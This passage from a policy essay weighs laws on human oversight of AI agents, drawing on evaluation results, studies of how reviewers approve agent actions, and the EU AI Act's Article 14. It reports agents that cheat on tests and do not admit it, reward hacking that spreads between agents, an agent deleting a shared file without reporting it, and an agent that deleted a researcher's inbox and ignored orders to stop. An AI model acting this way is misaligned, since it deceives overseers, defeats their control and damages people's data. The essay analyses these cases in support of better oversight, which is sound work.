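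An agent also usually writes the account of its work that the supervisor reads, and that account may be wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. A supervisor who relies on the agent's summary might therefore miss the cases that matter most. Trucking has no real counterpart to this problem, because a crash leaves evidence that the software can't edit.

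Agents that work together can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Failures may therefore come in clusters, so a supervisor could see none for a week and then suddenly face hundreds.

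### How much cheating rates differ

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures *reward hacking*, or getting credit for a task by cheating. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

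| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The scenarios presumably give agents a good opportunity to cheat, so the rates probably overstate how often these models cheat in everyday work. The rates also don't measure how much damage each cheat would do. The ranking is still useful because every model faced the same scenarios.

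A law that required the same supervision of every model would fit these results badly, just as a fixed expiry date fits trucks badly. A company's trustworthiness, Smith's proxy for vehicle safety, would also be a poor basis for setting the level of supervision, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A regulator could instead use each model's test result, but developers would then have a reason to train their models to pass the test. Gray Swan tries to limit this problem by keeping its scenarios private.

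### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a general human-oversight requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that writes ordinary business software probably falls outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text with the 2026 amendments.

The article starts with the design of the system. The *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, to carry out. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

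- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Almost all of Article 14 concerns what a person must be *able* to do. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve actions beforehand or to review a particular share of them. One supervisor might lawfully watch a hundred agents if the regulator accepted that this person could oversee them effectively.

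The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in camera footage. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. A second person might have caught the false match that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit. But the two-person rule doesn't apply to police or border authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so it could be absent in cases where a mistake would lead to someone being detained.

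The law's treatment of automation bias is weak. The provider must enable the overseer "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. Awareness doesn't seem to help much, and even training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the result doesn't support a law that relies on awareness.

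Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the Act's history to explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias it names. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, the provider designs the screen that shows a reviewer each recommendation, but the deployer decides how many cases the reviewer must finish in a morning. If the reviewer starts accepting everything, each company can blame the other. A regulator could avoid this problem by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and measuring how many the reviewer rejects, though Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

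No company has to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no evidence of how well it works. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems on the act's list of uses, which includes hiring. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the trade group Leaseurope.

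### What happens when people approve agents' actions

Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone isn't evidence that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Counting how many dangerous commands people block is a better test. According to the website Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, except that Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of what they were looking for.

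Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used the comparison to justify making automated review the default for most of its plans, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

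Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under deadline pressure.

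*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

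People also miss errors in finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers using an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

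An obvious failure made the programmers more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor's alertness after an incident may be a poor guide to their alertness a week later. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results. The feedback may have helped, as it seems to help other reviewers, but they had also had more practice.

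Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result, as well as by approving its actions. According to Hyrax, users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans and 3% of individual approval prompts. People may find it easier to compare a plan with what they wanted than to judge a single command. But the agent may not follow the plan, so a law that required approval only of plans could let it take actions no one had approved.

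Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent increasingly work on the loop, monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action. They let it run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent actively and that lawmakers shouldn't require people to approve every action. However, the interruptions are weak evidence of safety because they don't show how many dangerous actions users would have stopped. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

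### Whether models can help people check

A model could help supervisors by sorting an agent's actions and sending them only the doubtful ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the agent's assigned task.

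| Who decided | Decisions per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model cleared eight actions and the person decided the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | About 40% |

All seven excess actions were among the ten the model passed on to people, who then approved nearly half of the excess ones. Sorting thus saved time without improving people's judgment. Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants usually chose "ask me" over "always" or "never", and then said yes when asked. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. At least 84% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

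Better displays have had similarly limited effects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it than with the ordinary display (Hedges' *g* = 0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). The study may have been too small to detect a real benefit, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

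None of these experiments shows that a model can help people judge work they could not have judged alone. In the strongest result for models, Anthropic's comparison, a model replaced the human reviewer and caught 89% of dangerous commands. That is useful, but it does not settle who checks the model. Yan also built a classifier that sorted tools by their possible consequences. In a simulation of rules banning certain kinds of action, it let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave inconsistent answers about what five of them do.

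### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight hours each on nothing else. If they caught harmful actions at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's comparison, they would stop an average of 0.7 of the five each day, and on nearly half of all days they would stop none.

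A reviewer who checks a random 2% of the actions reviews 200 of them in 100 minutes. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five harmful actions (1 − 0.98^5). Even if it includes one, the reviewer still has to recognize it, and if the review takes place after the action, the harm may already be done.

Sampling works much better against problems that persist or spread. If the agents took five harmful actions every day, a month of daily 2% samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If cheating spread from agent to agent and harmful actions rose to 100 in a day, that day's sample would have an 87% chance. A reviewer who found one could then check the agents that had worked with the one responsible. Vaid's results suggest this would be far more productive than drawing another random sample.

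Limiting approval to irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, saves the most time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. In the example, that is 80 actions a day, which one person could review in 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Even at five minutes each, one person could finish in less than seven hours. A person who sees 80 requests a day also has less reason to approve them without reading them than one who sees a thousand.

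However, a person or a program has to identify those 80 actions first. If software missed 14% of them, the same share of tools that Yan's classifier missed, about 11 irreversible actions would go ahead each day without approval. The 0.8% estimate also comes from Anthropic's own model, which classified each action in isolation. Several actions that look reversible on their own can do permanent damage together.

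An automated monitor that caught 89% of harmful actions would stop four or five of the five harmful actions in the example, along with some harmless ones. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. At that rate, a monitor would block 400 actions a day in the example, and a person could review them in about three hours and 20 minutes. If that person had to decide whether each blocked action should go ahead, much of the benefit could disappear, because people approve so many of the requests they receive. It would probably be better to let the monitor's decision stand unless someone appeals, and to have people regularly test the monitor by planting harmful actions.

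### What a law could require

The example leaves a legislature with several possible duties. It could combine them, but a law against requiring human oversight would limit its choice. A ban worded like Florida's waiver for driverless cars, extended to every duty to have a person operate, monitor, approve or review an AI system, would treat them as follows:

| Duty | Human time in the example | Could a state still require it under such a ban? |
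|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 83 hours a day | No |
| Approval of irreversible actions | 40 minutes a day | No |
| Power to stop the agents | None until something goes wrong | A stop button, yes; a person to watch and use it, no |
| Random sampling and audit | 100 minutes a day for 2% | No, if people must do the reviewing |
| Automated monitor answerable to people | About 3 hours 20 minutes a day | The monitor, yes; the people, no |
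| Incident reports | None until something goes wrong | Yes |

A general ban on state AI rules, like the 2025 House moratorium, would block all six, except where its exemptions for general laws and criminal penalties apply. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite of the ban in the table. For catastrophic risks, it would stop states from requiring AI developers to report incidents or undergo outside audits, which take little staff time, but would still let states require human approval of every action, which is the least effective approach.

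The details of a stop power matter more for agents than for trucks. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. A useful law would therefore require an external control that cuts off the agent's access even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. It should also define a safe halt, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

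Incident reports take little effort and could supply the safety record that agents lack. For that, a company would have to report how many actions its agents took as well as how many went wrong. It would also need logs that the agents can't alter, since an agent may finish a task without reporting what it broke. Reports can't prevent the first accident of a new kind, so they can supplement a monitor or the power to stop an agent but can't replace either.

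### How the three positions would respond

People who want to forbid oversight requirements have strong evidence in a test where software caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. A legislature that had required human approval of every action in 2025 would have kept people clicking "yes" after a better method was available. Lobel's argument for a duty to automate where machines do better goes further than forbidding oversight requirements, since it might require the use of the automated reviewer.

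But the test is evidence only against requiring approval for every action, and the other duties could still be worthwhile. Anthropic itself draws a narrower conclusion than a ban. It wants oversight rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, which is close to the approach of Article 14. Supporters of a ban might answer that companies will oversee their agents anyway, because they don't want agents to delete their files. That argument is convincing when the user bears the damage, but less so when an agent deletes another team's file or hacks another company.

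Opponents of these bans can argue that AI agents change quickly and differ widely. A legislature can't know in 2026 which models companies will use in 2030, and a ban would protect a model that cheats in 63% of test runs as fully as one that cheats in 0.8%. The speed of change also weakens their case, because an agency could adopt a rule that suits this year's agents and take years to revise it. A union might defend human approval of every action as a way to preserve jobs, since the work would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time positions. But the work would consist of pressing a button, and few people would do it well for long.

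Green would probably reject approval of every action as a safeguard because it fails Green's test. Green might also object to Article 14, because Article 14 assumes that people can oversee a system effectively if the provider enables them to. Green might say that a government agency shouldn't use a model with a very high cheating rate at all.

Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet for agents than for trucks. Nobody can stage thousands of dangerous failures on a public highway to see how many a monitor catches, but a regulator can safely plant harmful commands in an agent's simulated workspace, randomly assign people to different forms of review, and count the commands they block. A state considering a rule that people must approve irreversible actions could run such a trial in a few weeks before adopting the rule, and repeat the trial when a new generation of models arrived.
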